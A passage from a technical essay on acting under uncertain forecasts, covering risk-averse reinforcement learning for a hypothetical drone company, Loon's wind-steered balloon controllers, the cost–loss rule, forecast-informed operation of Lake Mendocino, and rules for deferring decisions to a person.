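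Two limitations matter for a drone company. First, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the policies in the standard simulator, which served as the real environment. This is common in such comparisons, but a company with only flight logs could not do it. Second, their proof that the Bayesian approach can beat the robust one assumes that the true model is among the candidates. They recommend NEUBAY where the policy can safely adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

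### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Conditional value at risk at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the Bayesian average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero. Equivalently, it is the lowest average return an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 1/α.

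Suppose the drone company cares about its average earnings in each season and bad seasons have probability q. If it always takes the short route and α is at least q, the conditional value at risk is

7.8 − 11q/α.

With α = 5%, the company treats a bad season as 20 times more likely than it is. The short route scores 7.58 if bad seasons come once in a thousand years, so the company takes it, but 5.6 if they come once in a hundred years, so the company prefers the sheltered route. The short route has the better ordinary Bayesian average in both cases, while a robust policy with 12% in its set always avoids that route.

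Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply this measure to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They prove that the adversary can make both bad models and bad events within a model more likely, as long as the factors by which it changes the probabilities along any history multiply to at most 1/α. With α = 5%, the limit is 20, so it could double the probability of a bad season and make a particular sequence of losses ten times as likely. The measure thus protects against both model uncertainty and chance. Ordinary robust training averages over chance within each model, which Rigter considers natural for a policy that runs many times.

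Their algorithm extends BAMCP with an adversary that changes the transition probabilities during the search. In one test, a simulated car had to reach its destination over four types of road whose travel times it did not know at first. Over 2,000 trips, the average returns were:

| Objective | All trips | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (BAMCP) | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Worst 20% | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
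| Worst 3% | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

Protecting against the worst 3% of trips lowered the average return by about 40%, so the choice of α matters a lot. The method also scales poorly because it has to recalculate the belief throughout the search tree, which rules out complex priors. Rigter and colleagues drew every test environment from the prior that the algorithm used, so the results do not show how well it performs when the prior is wrong. The method reweights models by multiplying their probabilities, so a model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero.

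### Choosing an approach

The Bayesian average suits a company that can justify its prior, flies often enough to benefit from what it learns, and can replace the drones it loses while learning. With five flights or fewer, trying the short route is not worthwhile. Losses the company cannot replace are another reason not to experiment, because it may not survive to use the information. Conditional value at risk is preferable if the prior is sound but a poor season would do more harm than its effect on the average shows, for example because the company could not pay its staff.

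Robust training is the better choice if nobody can defend the probabilities or if early losses are unacceptable. It also handles the 5% season correctly, even though no candidate has that rate. A robust policy that prepares for 12% takes the sheltered route, which is right at 5%, while the Bayesian policy with the same two candidates ends up on the short route. But the robust policy succeeds here because its set extends to 12%. If the set had stopped at 3%, the robust policy would have chosen the short route too.

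The company can also combine the approaches by running the Bayesian policy only while its candidate models remain plausible. At a true loss rate of 5%, 200 flights would typically produce 10 losses. Under either the 2% or the 12% model, a result at least that far from the expected number of losses has a probability below 1%, so the company could reject both models and return to the sheltered route. By then it would have earned 300 less than if it had taken the sheltered route from the start.

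## Balloons steered by wind forecasts

By 2020, Loon, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, was steering its balloons with a policy trained to cope with errors in wind forecasts. The balloons provided internet access from the stratosphere, about twice as high as airliners fly, and had no propulsion. To move in a given direction, a balloon had to rise or sink to a height where the wind blew that way.

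The aim was to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a point on the ground. To sink, the balloon pumped in air as ballast, which took a lot of power. Releasing the air to rise took almost none. Solar panels supplied the power by day, but at night the balloon relied on batteries, which also ran its communications equipment. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Loon's chief technology officer (Candido, 2020), puts the number of possible action sequences at about 3⁹⁶⁰, which corresponds to choosing between up, down and stay every three minutes for two days. That is too many to check, and the result of each sequence depends on winds that nobody has measured.

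### How wrong the winds are

The best recent measurements of wind errors come from 25 research balloons that drifted over the tropics between 2019 and 2022, at heights of 18 to 21 kilometres. In *Strateole 2 balloons reveal persistent errors in reanalyzed winds and trajectory calculations*, Cadiou, Plougonven and colleagues compared the balloons' movements with the winds in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The errors in ERA5's winds had a standard deviation of 3.8 metres per second east–west and 3.2 north–south. A steady error of 3.8 metres per second would carry a balloon from the centre of Loon's circle to its edge in less than four hours.

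ERA5 also made the prevailing westerly winds too weak, giving an average east–west error of −2.1 metres per second. At least 1 metre per second of this arises because some large atmospheric waves carry balloons along with them, so the balloons spend extra time in the strong winds that ERA5 underestimates.

When the team used ERA5 winds to calculate where a balloon would be after 24 hours, half the positions were wrong by more than 260 kilometres and a tenth by more than 600. Real forecasts did only slightly worse, with position errors that varied about 10% more. Most of the error therefore comes from the estimate of the current winds. Direct measurements are scarce in the tropical stratosphere, and near the equator satellite temperature readings reveal little about the wind.

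For a balloon, the wind's direction matters at least as much as its speed. If the forecast wind is 3 metres per second towards the station and the error is −4 metres per second, the balloon drifts away from the station at 1 metre per second. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB*, another balloon simulator, comes with a warning that forecasts often have large errors in wind direction, occasionally up to 180 degrees.

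Many of these errors persist. In the data of Cadiou and colleagues, each extra metre per second of error in the initial east–west wind was associated with about 52 kilometres of extra position error a day later, roughly 60% of what a constant error would produce. For north–south winds the figure was only about 27%, because those errors change faster and partly cancel. A balloon that measures the wind around it can therefore learn something about the forecast's error for the rest of the day.

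### Correcting the forecast in flight

Loon used a Gaussian process for this. The software compared the winds the balloon had met with the forecast and estimated the error at heights the balloon had not visited. The corrected wind at height l is

ŵ(l) = w₀(l) + g(l),

where w₀ is the forecast and g is the estimated error. This is Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy function, refitted during the flight.

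Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 metres per second, and the balloon measures a wind 4 metres per second stronger than forecast. At a nearby height, where errors have a 0.9 correlation with those at the balloon, the Gaussian process adds 3.6 to the forecast, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.7. At a distant height, where the correlation is 0.2, it adds only 0.8, and the standard deviation is still 3.9. A delivery drone could similarly use gusts on the first stretch of its route to correct the forecast for the rest.

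The neural network received the corrected winds, a measure of their uncertainty, and information about the balloon itself, such as its battery charge. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes this input for the public simulator that Google later released. Osprey's *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* also lists the winds' statistical uncertainty among the training inputs for the original controller, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2020.

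### Training on altered winds

Bellemare and colleagues trained the network on past winds from ERA5 with random noise added, so the simulated balloon met winds that differed from its forecast, as a real balloon does. This is domain randomization applied to wind instead of to masses and friction. According to the newsletter article *How to Drive a Balloon*, the reward was highest within 50 kilometres of the station and halved with every further 100 kilometres. The network was trained for tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

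Unlike MOPO, this design does not require users to choose a penalty for uncertainty. A policy that relies too much on uncertain winds drifts out of range more often in training and earns less reward, so it can learn how much to rely on winds at each level of uncertainty. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated errors match real ones. If the simulated errors faded within an hour while the real ones lasted all day, for example, the policy would learn to give the in-flight corrections too little weight.

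Loon also added a safety layer that could overrule the network. In the public simulator, this layer stops the pump from taking in air when the battery falls below 2.5% of its capacity, and allows it again above 5%. This rule uses the battery reading, not a forecast, so it still works when the forecast is completely wrong. However, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a balloon can still run out of power, fly too low or reach a dangerous internal pressure in extreme conditions.

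### Thirty-nine days over the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew two balloons near each other over Peru, one using an early version of the learned controller and the other using StationSeeker, the company's hand-written controller. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, but a single pair of balloons is weak evidence.

The larger test was over the equatorial Pacific, at a location where StationSeeker already performed very well. A later version of the learned controller, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons there for 39 days, totaling nearly 3,000 flight hours. Candido reports that it kept them in range more often than StationSeeker while using less power, and *How to Drive a Balloon* gives the improvement as "7 percent more often". StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target, overshoot and turn back. The learned controller moved more slowly and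 would stay anywhere inside the circle, which saved energy for when the wind carried a balloon out.

These flights are good evidence that a policy trained in altered winds can work in real ones. They do not show how much the uncertainty input contributed, because StationSeeker differed in many other ways, and Loon's conventional system used Gaussian processes too. Osprey notes that disturbances from higher latitudes reached the tropical stratosphere during the campaign and probably made useful winds easier to find. The controller might do less well at other latitudes, where the winds offer fewer choices of direction.

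### A planner that optimises through the forecast

For several years, researchers compared learned balloon controllers mainly with hand-written rules. They assumed that planning through uncertain winds would be impractical, and *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats this view. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by comparing a planner with Perciatelli44, a learned controller.

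Model predictive control simulates a plan, improves it, carries out the first part and then plans again from wherever the system has ended up. The team rewrote the balloon simulator so that a computer could calculate how a small change in each action would affect the whole flight. Every 72 minutes, their planner does the following:

1. It updates the wind estimate with the same kind of Gaussian process that Loon used.
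2. It simulates about 100 rough 12-hour plans, most of which move to a random height and stay near it, and keeps the best.
3. It adjusts the 240 actions in that plan up to 100 times, each time in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest.
4. It carries out the first 24 actions.

The penalty at each step is the squared distance from the station in kilometres, plus up to 2,500 for a low battery. A battery at 10% adds 1,250, about the same as being 35 kilometres from the station.

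Both controllers flew the same 10,000 simulated two-day flights, at random places within 10 degrees of the equator:

| | Planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Power-safety violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computation per step | 0.131 seconds | 0.0011 seconds |

The planner kept the balloon in range for 1.8 hours a day longer than the learned controller did. It used about 120 times as much computation, but it took only an eighth of a second to compute each action, which is fast enough for a balloon. It also scored higher on the reward that the learned controller was trained to maximise, so different goals do not explain the result.

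The team also tried a planner that samples 512 random plans and combines them, giving the better ones more weight. Over 1,000 flights it kept the balloon in range 30.1% of the time, about the same as the learned controller's 29.6%. But 92 of those flights ended early because the balloon's internal pressure rose too high, which never happened with the other two controllers.

### A corrected forecast beats a fuller one

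The planner uses a crude wind model, which assumes that the corrected winds directly above and below the balloon will stay the same everywhere for the next 12 hours. Another version used the full forecast, which includes changes over time and distance but not the in-flight correction. It kept the balloon in range less often. Averaging the two wind models worked slightly better than using either alone.

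This correction probably suits the simulator because the noise added to the forecast varies smoothly, so an error measured at one height helps to estimate the errors at nearby heights. The balloon measurements suggest that real errors often behave similarly, at least for east–west winds.

Time in range rose as the planning horizon grew from 90 minutes to 12 hours, then fell at 24 hours. This peak is consistent with a safe horizon, since the assumption of constant winds becomes less accurate the further ahead the plan extends. But a 24-hour plan also has twice as many actions to adjust in the same number of rounds, so poorer optimisation may also have contributed. Replanning more often also increased time in range, though the gain shrank each time the interval was halved.

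### Why more noise reverses the result

Pasetsky and colleagues then multiplied the difference between the forecast and the simulated wind by a factor μ:

real wind = forecast + μ × noise.

The planner's lead shrank as μ grew. The two controllers performed equally well at about μ = 3, three times the normal noise, and the learned controller did better beyond that. The team ran only 100 flights at each noise level, so that value of μ is approximate.

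The planner does worse because it scores each plan as if its wind estimate were exact, without using the uncertainty that the Gaussian process also provides. Suppose a balloon can choose between two heights for the next three hours. The planner predicts that the balloon will end up 10 kilometres from the station at the first height, which it has just visited, and 0 kilometres away at the second, which it has not visited. The standard deviation of the wind error is 0.4 metres per second at the first height and 1.7 at the second. The planner still chooses the second height because the predicted distance is shorter.

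With normal noise, this hardly matters. If the wind error lasts the whole three hours and acts along one line, the position error at the second height has a standard deviation of about 18 kilometres, and the balloon is still in range 99% of the time. With three times the noise, the planner makes the same choice, but the standard deviation rises to 55 kilometres and the balloon is in range only 64% of the time. At the first height, the balloon would still be in range 99.9% of the time.

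A planner could account for this with little extra mathematics. The expected squared distance is the square of the predicted distance plus the variance of the position error. At normal noise this is about 120 for the first height and 340 for the second, so a planner that included the variance would already choose the first. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest using the Gaussian process's uncertainty in future versions but have not tested this.

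Their explanation for the learned controller's robustness is more tentative. The software compresses wind speeds to keep them within a maximum value before passing them to the network. Extreme winds therefore produce inputs similar to those for strong winds, and the policy may respond in ways that worked in training. They do not know whether the controller's training included winds as strong as those in the test.

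The uncertainty input offers another explanation. The planner and the network received the same wind estimates, but only the network also received their uncertainty, although Pasetsky and colleagues describe the two as having the same wind information. The network could have learned to prefer heights where the estimate was reliable. However, if a Gaussian process has fixed settings, its uncertainty depends on where and when the balloon measured the wind, not on how large the errors were. Tripling the noise would then leave the uncertainty input unchanged. The input would still show which heights were the least certain, but not that all of them had become less certain than usual. Retraining the network without the uncertainty input, and again without the compression, would show which of the two matters.

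### What a simulated contest leaves open

Pasetsky and colleagues could not tell whether the planner leads at normal noise because the network cannot represent a strategy as good as the planner's or because the network's training stopped too early. They propose training the same network to imitate the planner. If it matched the planner's results, the cause would be that training stopped too early.

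*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Perciatelli44 trained for more than a month in Loon's own simulator, but for only 14 million steps in the public one where the contest took place. Google has reported results for a version with further training but has not released it. That version's reported time in range is about 34% or 38%, depending on the source. If the higher figure is right, more training removes most of the gap.

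The simulator also gave the planner an advantage that it would not have in the stratosphere. By default, the planner used the simulator's own model of the balloon, so its predictions could be wrong only about the wind. The team partly addressed this by replacing the planner's pump, temperature and battery calculations with rough constants, and even the crudest version beat the learned controller. No version was tested with a sticking valve or a slow leak.

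The noise test is harder to apply to real winds because it multiplied every error by the same factor, whereas real errors are small on some days and very large on others. In the measurements of Cadiou and colleagues, one in ten calculated positions was wrong by more than 2.3 times the median error. An operator would need to know how the planner performs on days with very large errors. Loon closed in 2021, so a comparison in real winds would need another operator's balloons.

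## Choosing between acting and taking precautions on an uncertain forecast

An operator with a well-calibrated forecast still has to decide how likely a danger must be before a precaution is worth taking. Meteorologists have studied this decision since the early twentieth century, and their answer is simple enough to build into a policy. Allan Murphy developed much of the theory from the 1960s onwards.

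### The cost–loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the dangerous event happens, and that without the precaution the event causes a loss L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is cheaper when C is less than pL, so the user should take it when

p > C/L.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule this way and calls C/L the user's cost–loss ratio.

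For the drone, the precaution is the sheltered route. It lowers the payoff by 4, from 10 to 6, but avoids a possible drop of 110, the difference in payoff between a delivered parcel and a lost drone. The break-even probability of losing the drone is therefore 4/110, or 3.64%. Suppose the company has 50 equally likely forecasts for a flight. If one shows the drone being lost, the probability is 2% and the drone should take the short route. If two do, the probability is 4% and it should take the sheltered route, even though the other 48 forecasts show a safe flight.

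Most precautions taken under this rule turn out to be unnecessary. At a loss probability of 4%, 96 of every 100 diverted drones would have arrived safely by the short route. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that a threshold above C/L can work better when false alarms make people stop obeying warnings. A policy follows its rule every time, but managers who see 96 needless detours may start to overrule the policy.

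The rule minimises the average expense, but some users care more about limiting unusually large losses. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The user minimised the average monthly expense by taking the precaution on 8% of the safe days, but had to take it on 23% of them to minimise the expense of an unusually bad month. A company that could not survive several losses in one month should therefore set its threshold for diverting drones below 3.64%.

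### Overconfidence at low thresholds

An ensemble with too little spread does the most harm to users with low thresholds. Suppose the spread is only 0.7 times the actual error, the errors are normally distributed, and the event is a gust above some limit. When the ensemble's probability is exactly at a user's threshold, the true probability is:

| User's threshold | True probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
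| 20% | 28% |
| 3.64% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 5.2% |

A user with a threshold of 50% loses nothing, because the decision depends only on whether the mean forecast is above or below the limit. At the drone's threshold, the true probability is almost three times the stated one, so the short route is worth −1.5 instead of 6.

Richardson recommends correcting such probabilities by relabelling them from past results. In this example, the drone should switch routes when the ensemble gives a probability of only 0.5%. Counting members cannot produce a probability that low, since one member out of 50 represents 2%, so the company has to widen the ensemble's spread first.

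Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 50 sometimes leads to the wrong choice at this threshold, because the number of members that predict a loss varies by chance. If the true loss probability is 2%, two or more members will predict a loss 26% of the time, and the drone will take a needless detour. If it is 8%, fewer than two will predict a loss 8% of the time, and the drone will take a short route worth only 1.2. With 500 members, the chance of a needless detour when the true probability is 2% falls below 1%. In Richardson's calculations for idealised ensembles, most users gain little beyond about 50 members, but users with low cost–loss ratios can benefit from several hundred when the event is rare.

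### What a forecast is worth to different users

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions. Meteorologists measure the value of a forecast to a particular user as

V = (E₀ − E)/(E₀ − E*),

where E is the user's average expense with the forecast and E* is the expense with a perfect one. E₀ is the expense without any forecast, when the user knows only how often the event happens and so either always or never takes the precaution. V is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a useless one, and it is negative if the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

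Suppose someone offers the drone company a forecast of whether the coming season will be good or bad. Without it, the company always takes the sheltered route, at an expense of 4 per flight. A perfect forecast of every loss would divert only the 4% of flights that needed it, for an average expense of 0.16. With the season forecast, the company can match its route to the season and earn 7.44 per flight on average. That is 2.56 less than a safe short flight pays, so

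V = (4 − 2.56)/(4 − 0.16) = 0.375.

A forecast has value only if it can change a decision, so the same forecast is worthless to two other companies. One flies expensive drones and loses 1,000 with each, so its threshold is 0.4% and it takes the sheltered route even in good seasons. The other takes the short route even in bad seasons, because its drones are cheap and losing 20 with each puts its threshold at 13%.

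The value of real forecasts also depends on the user. Richardson examined ECMWF's single forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 millimetre of rain in a day. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The ensemble was worth more to every user and had value over a much wider range of ratios. The wider range matters because most ratios that economists have estimated are low. Richardson lists 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The drone's ratio of 0.036 is typical of these, and a company with only a single forecast might do better to ignore it and always take the sheltered route.

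The Brier score can hide this value because, when rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the long-run frequency, it equals the average value for users spread evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1. For heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, ECMWF's ensemble had a rescaled score of only 0.06, yet it gave some users with low ratios around 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

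### How Lake Mendocino uses an ensemble

The operators of Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, face a harder choice than the drone company because both their options are risky. If they keep the lake too full, a storm can send water over the emergency spillway, which has no gates. If they keep it too low and no more rain comes, towns, farms and endangered salmon downstream may run short of water.

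The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the dam and controls flood releases, and the local utility Sonoma Water manages the water supply. For decades, a fixed schedule called the guide curve limited how much water the lake was allowed to hold on each date. The limit was 68,400 acre-feet in midwinter and 111,000 in summer (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Operators had to release any water above the limit, even when the forecast was for dry weather.

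Chris Delaney, an engineer at Sonoma Water, built the first version of an alternative called Ensemble Forecast Operations in 2015. Each day, it works as follows:

1. The National Weather Service supplies 61 forecasts of the flow into the lake over the next 15 days.
2. For each forecast, the software calculates how much water the lake would hold on each day if the operators made no flood release.
3. For each day, it counts the share of forecasts in which the lake rises above 111,000 acre-feet.
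4. It compares that share with the risk that the operators tolerate at that lead time.
5. If the share is too high, it calculates a release that would bring the risk within tolerance. It repeats this for every day and proposes the largest release, within the limits of the outlet and without adding to flooding downstream.

Suppose the tolerated risk eight days ahead is 10%, so up to 6 of the 61 forecasts may exceed the limit, but 12 do. The operators then have to release enough water to bring the seventh-highest forecast down to the limit of 111,000 acre-feet. If that forecast reaches 115,000, they have to release 4,000 acre-feet over the eight days.

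The tolerated risk serves as C/L, but it changes with lead time, staying at zero for the first five days and then gradually rising. Operators can accept more risk further ahead because they will get a new forecast tomorrow and still have time to act on it. They can't wait too long, though, because at moderate lake levels the rules limit releases to 4,000 cubic feet per second, or about 7,900 acre-feet a day, so making room for 20,000 acre-feet takes at least two and a half days.

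### Choosing the tolerated risk

In *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions*, Delaney, Hartman and colleagues chose the tolerance curve by simulating the lake from 1985 to 2010 with hindcasts. They scored each candidate curve higher for leaving more water in the lake on 10 May, when the flood season ends, and lower for causing more flooding downstream. Any spill over the emergency spillway reduced the score to zero, because operators had said they strongly wanted to avoid spills.

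To test the procedure, they split the 26 years into 16 for training and 10 for testing, in five ways. In four trials, the best curve from the training years also avoided a spill in the test years. In the fifth, the training years did not include the flood of February 1986, the largest in the period. The best curve from those years kept more water in the lake, and the lake spilled when the flood came.

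With the final curve, median storage on 10 May was 33% higher than under the existing rules, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions* (2020), a summary by CW3E, the weather research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The frequency of floods downstream did not change markedly. *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*, by Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the simulation, which shows how the method can improve both water supply and safety. Before the 1986 flood, the method released water for seven days and brought the lake below the guide curve, whereas under the existing rules the simulated lake spilled. After the flood, the forecast was dry, so the method kept the floodwater, while the existing rules required its release.

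The flood results depend on a few large storms, so they are weaker evidence than the storage results. The biggest flood on record, in 1964, came before the simulated period. The hindcasts also tended to predict too little inflow from December to March, though they were more reliable when they predicted large inflows. The success in 1986 involved some luck, because the forecasts showed a large inflow several days too early, which prompted the early releases. When hydrologists simulated the same flood with artificial forecasts of similar quality, the lake spilled in most cases.

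### The rules adopted in 2025

After seven years of trials, the Corps put a new water control manual into force in October 2025. It lets operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of water in the space the old rules reserved for floods, when forecasts and decision tools indicate this is safe (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino*, 2025).

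The manual is more cautious than the simulated method. According to the local water district's summary on RRFC's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)* page, the Corps's draft assessment of July 2025 relied on single five-day streamflow forecasts, not the 15-day ensemble. It also left operators with full authority, so they can refuse to store the extra water whatever the forecast. The ensemble still informs their decisions. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* reports that Sonoma Water runs the software at least once a day in winter and spring and recommends releases, and the Corps decides.

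A single forecast gives no probability, so the fixed limit of 11,650 acre-feet has to serve as the safety margin. It limits the damage from a bad forecast but also prevents operators from storing more when all 61 forecasts are dry. CW3E's *Publication Notice* on a 2026 simulation study describes the same trade-off. Planners that optimised releases over the whole forecast gained more from accurate forecasts but could be more sensitive to errors than simpler rules with shorter horizons.

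Sonoma Water reports that the new manual increased storage by 20% in its first year. In April 2026, the lake held 84,000 acre-feet, and one of the utility's engineers estimated that it would have held less than 68,000 without forecast-based operation, according to a news summary by the Water Education Foundation. The difference is larger than 11,650 acre-feet, so it presumably includes the effect of other rule changes. These are good results for water supply, but 2026 was drier than 2025, so the year provides little evidence of how the manual performs in a major flood.

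### Policies that take ensemble forecasts as input

Lake Mendocino's tolerance curve has only 15 numbers, but other teams train a complete policy that receives both the forecast and the state of the system. Giuliani, Zanutto and colleagues (2024) did this for a reservoir in *Mastering multi-scale ensemble forecasts using Reinforcement Learning* and compared several ways of using an ensemble. Policies were more robust when the team trained them on simulations with every ensemble member than when it used a single forecast or summary statistics. A mean can hide a rare danger, because the mean gust may look harmless even if two of the drone's 50 forecasts show a destructive one.

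Designers also have to choose which forecasts to include. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) makes that choice part of training. The algorithm simultaneously adjusts a dam's release rules and how it extracts information from forecasts, so it can learn, for instance, to use short forecasts for floods and long ones for water supply.

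A policy can also learn how much to rely on a forecast, as Loon's balloon controller could. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) compares a controller that plans from the forecast with learned policies in a simulated house with an electric car. Each learned policy has a guard, a simple rule that overrides it based on the measured indoor temperature. When the forecast became less accurate, the planner's uncomfortable hours rose from 103 to 1,443 a year, while its energy costs hardly changed. The learned controllers barely changed on either measure.

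Much of that protection came from the guard. With a perfect forecast, the best learned controller had 104 uncomfortable hours a year with the guard and 877 when the team removed it. When the team added the guard only after training, the figure was 196 hours. A policy therefore seems to do better if it trains with the rule that will override it, probably because it learns to avoid situations where the override works badly. However, the controller without the guard spent about 8% less on energy.

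### When forecast skill changes after training

A policy learns how reliable its forecasts are during training, but their reliability can change afterwards. Suppose the drone policy receives only the mean forecast of the strongest gust, and the forecast error had a standard deviation of 3 metres per second in training. With a gust limit of 16 metres per second, the policy learns to take the short route when the mean is below 10.6. If the weather service improves its model and the standard deviation falls to 2, the right cut-off is 12.4, and the policy makes needless detours when the mean is between 10.6 and 12.4. If the standard deviation rises to 4, the right cut-off is 8.8, but the policy still takes the short route at a forecast of 10.5, where the loss probability is now more than 8%.

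The cost–loss rule avoids this problem by separating the forecast from the decision. The threshold stays at 3.64% as long as engineers recalibrate the probability of a gust above 16 after every change in the weather model. A network that takes the raw ensemble as input has no equivalent fixed threshold, so the company needs to test it on hindcasts from each new version and perhaps retrain it.

Training without forecast errors causes a similar problem. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (2026) trained a language model to decide when a building should store cooling energy, with no forecast uncertainty in the reward. The team then gave it inaccurate forecasts of cooling demand, along with a warning and running statistics of the errors. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, was substantially more robust. Telling a policy that its forecasts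 are unreliable may not help much if its training never rewarded it for using that information.

Including forecast errors in training also has drawbacks. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) trained separate policies to restore electricity after an outage, using forecast errors from 0 to 25%. Larger errors made learning slower and rewards more variable, and even moderate errors reduced performance.

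Consistently overoptimistic forecasts do the most harm when the system has little in reserve. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) compared two policies for Brazil's hydroelectric system, one using forecasts that overestimated the flow into reservoirs and one using corrected forecasts. The gap between the policies widened when the reservoirs started low or fewer thermal power plants were available. A test with ample reserves would therefore understate the benefit of correcting the bias.

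### Reversible steps and waiting

When a forecast is too uncertain, a policy may do better by taking a step it can undo than by committing itself or giving up. Lake Mendocino's operators can release stored water later if a storm appears in the forecast, but they cannot recover water they have already released. Storing water is therefore reversible until a storm is too close for the outlet to release enough in time. Similarly, a drone can start on the short route and turn back after the first stretch if it keeps enough battery for the return.

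Waiting for the next forecast is worthwhile if the forecast could change the decision. Suppose the current loss probability is 4%, so the drone would take the sheltered route and earn 6. In an hour, a new forecast will give either 1%, with a probability of 80%, or 16%. If the drone waits, it can take the short route in the first case and the sheltered route in the second, for an average of

0.8 × 8.9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.32.

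Waiting is worth 2.32, minus any loss from the delay. If the new forecast could only be 3.8% or 4.2%, waiting would be worth nothing, because the drone would take the sheltered route either way.

### Safety margins and fallback actions

The cost–loss rule is easy to program as a safety margin. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of exceeding a limit is 3.64% when the limit is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The drone can take the short route only when the mean gust plus 1.8 times the spread is below 16. If the spread is only 0.7 times the actual error, the margin has to be 2.6 times the spread.

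Fallback actions protect against forecasts that are wrong in ways nobody anticipated. They work best when they depend on direct measurements, like the thermostat guard in the house or the battery rule on Loon's balloons. A drone could turn back whenever its own instruments measured a gust above 12 metres per second, whatever the forecast. The designer has to check that the fallback is safe in the conditions that trigger it. Turning back into a strong headwind may use more battery than continuing, so the drone may need to land or ask a person instead.

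Not acting on a forecast also has consequences. Releasing water from Lake Mendocino helps prevent floods but leaves less for dry periods. An operator who considered only flood risk would have released the extra 11,000 acre-feet kept in early 2020, which Sonoma Water estimates probably stopped the lake from running dry in October 2021.

The drone's sheltered route can be the wrong precaution for the same reason. Suppose the parcel contains a medicine that the patient needs quickly, and that late or failed delivery reduces the value of the outcome by a further 40. The sheltered route, which is too slow, is now worth −34. The short route is worth 10 if the drone arrives and −140 if it is lost. Compared with arriving by the short route, taking the sheltered route is worth 44 less and losing the drone is worth 150 less, so the threshold rises from 3.64% to 29%. The drone should take the short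 route even in a bad season, when the loss rate is 12%.

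## When to hand the decision to a person

A drone that turns back in strong wind follows a rule its designers chose in advance. In situations they did not foresee, a person who decides on the spot may be a better fallback. People also take time and make mistakes, so the policy needs a rule for when to ask them.

### Comparing the agent with the person

Suppose a program sorts images into two classes, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for refusing to answer. Under Chow's rule of 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, the program should answer only if one class has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers if the more likely class has a probability of 0.85 and refuses if that probability is 0.75.

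This rule uses only the program's own uncertainty. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes it as learning to defer in the special case where whoever receives the refused cases is always right. Real experts are sometimes wrong, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which extends a 2020 result by Mozannar and Sontag, has the program hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program is. The expert's chance of being right may change over time, for instance towards the end of a long shift.

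Asking usually costs something as well. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a fee for each consultation, which pays off when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the fee. The general rule is to hand over when

agent's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking.

High uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason to ask a person, because the person may be even less likely to be right. If a policy is 60% sure and the person would be right only 55% of the time, the policy should act. Even a policy that is 95% sure should ask if the person would be right 99% of the time and asking is less than 4% as bad as making a mistake.

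### What advice is worth to the drone company

Suppose an experienced pilot can tell whether the season is good or bad. With this advice, a single flight is worth 7.44 on average instead of 6, so the company should pay up to 1.44 for it. The figure depends on how likely the company already thinks a bad season is:

| Chance of a bad season | Best route without advice | Value of advice for one flight |
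|---|---|---|
| 5% | Short | 0.46 |
| 16.4% | Either | 1.51 |
| 20% | Sheltered | 1.44 |
| 50% | Sheltered | 0.90 |
| 90% | Sheltered | 0.18 |

The pilot's advice is worth most at a probability of 16.4%, where the two routes look equally good, even though the company is most uncertain about the season at 50%. The pilot can't do anything about chance, so asking doesn't help once the company knows the season.

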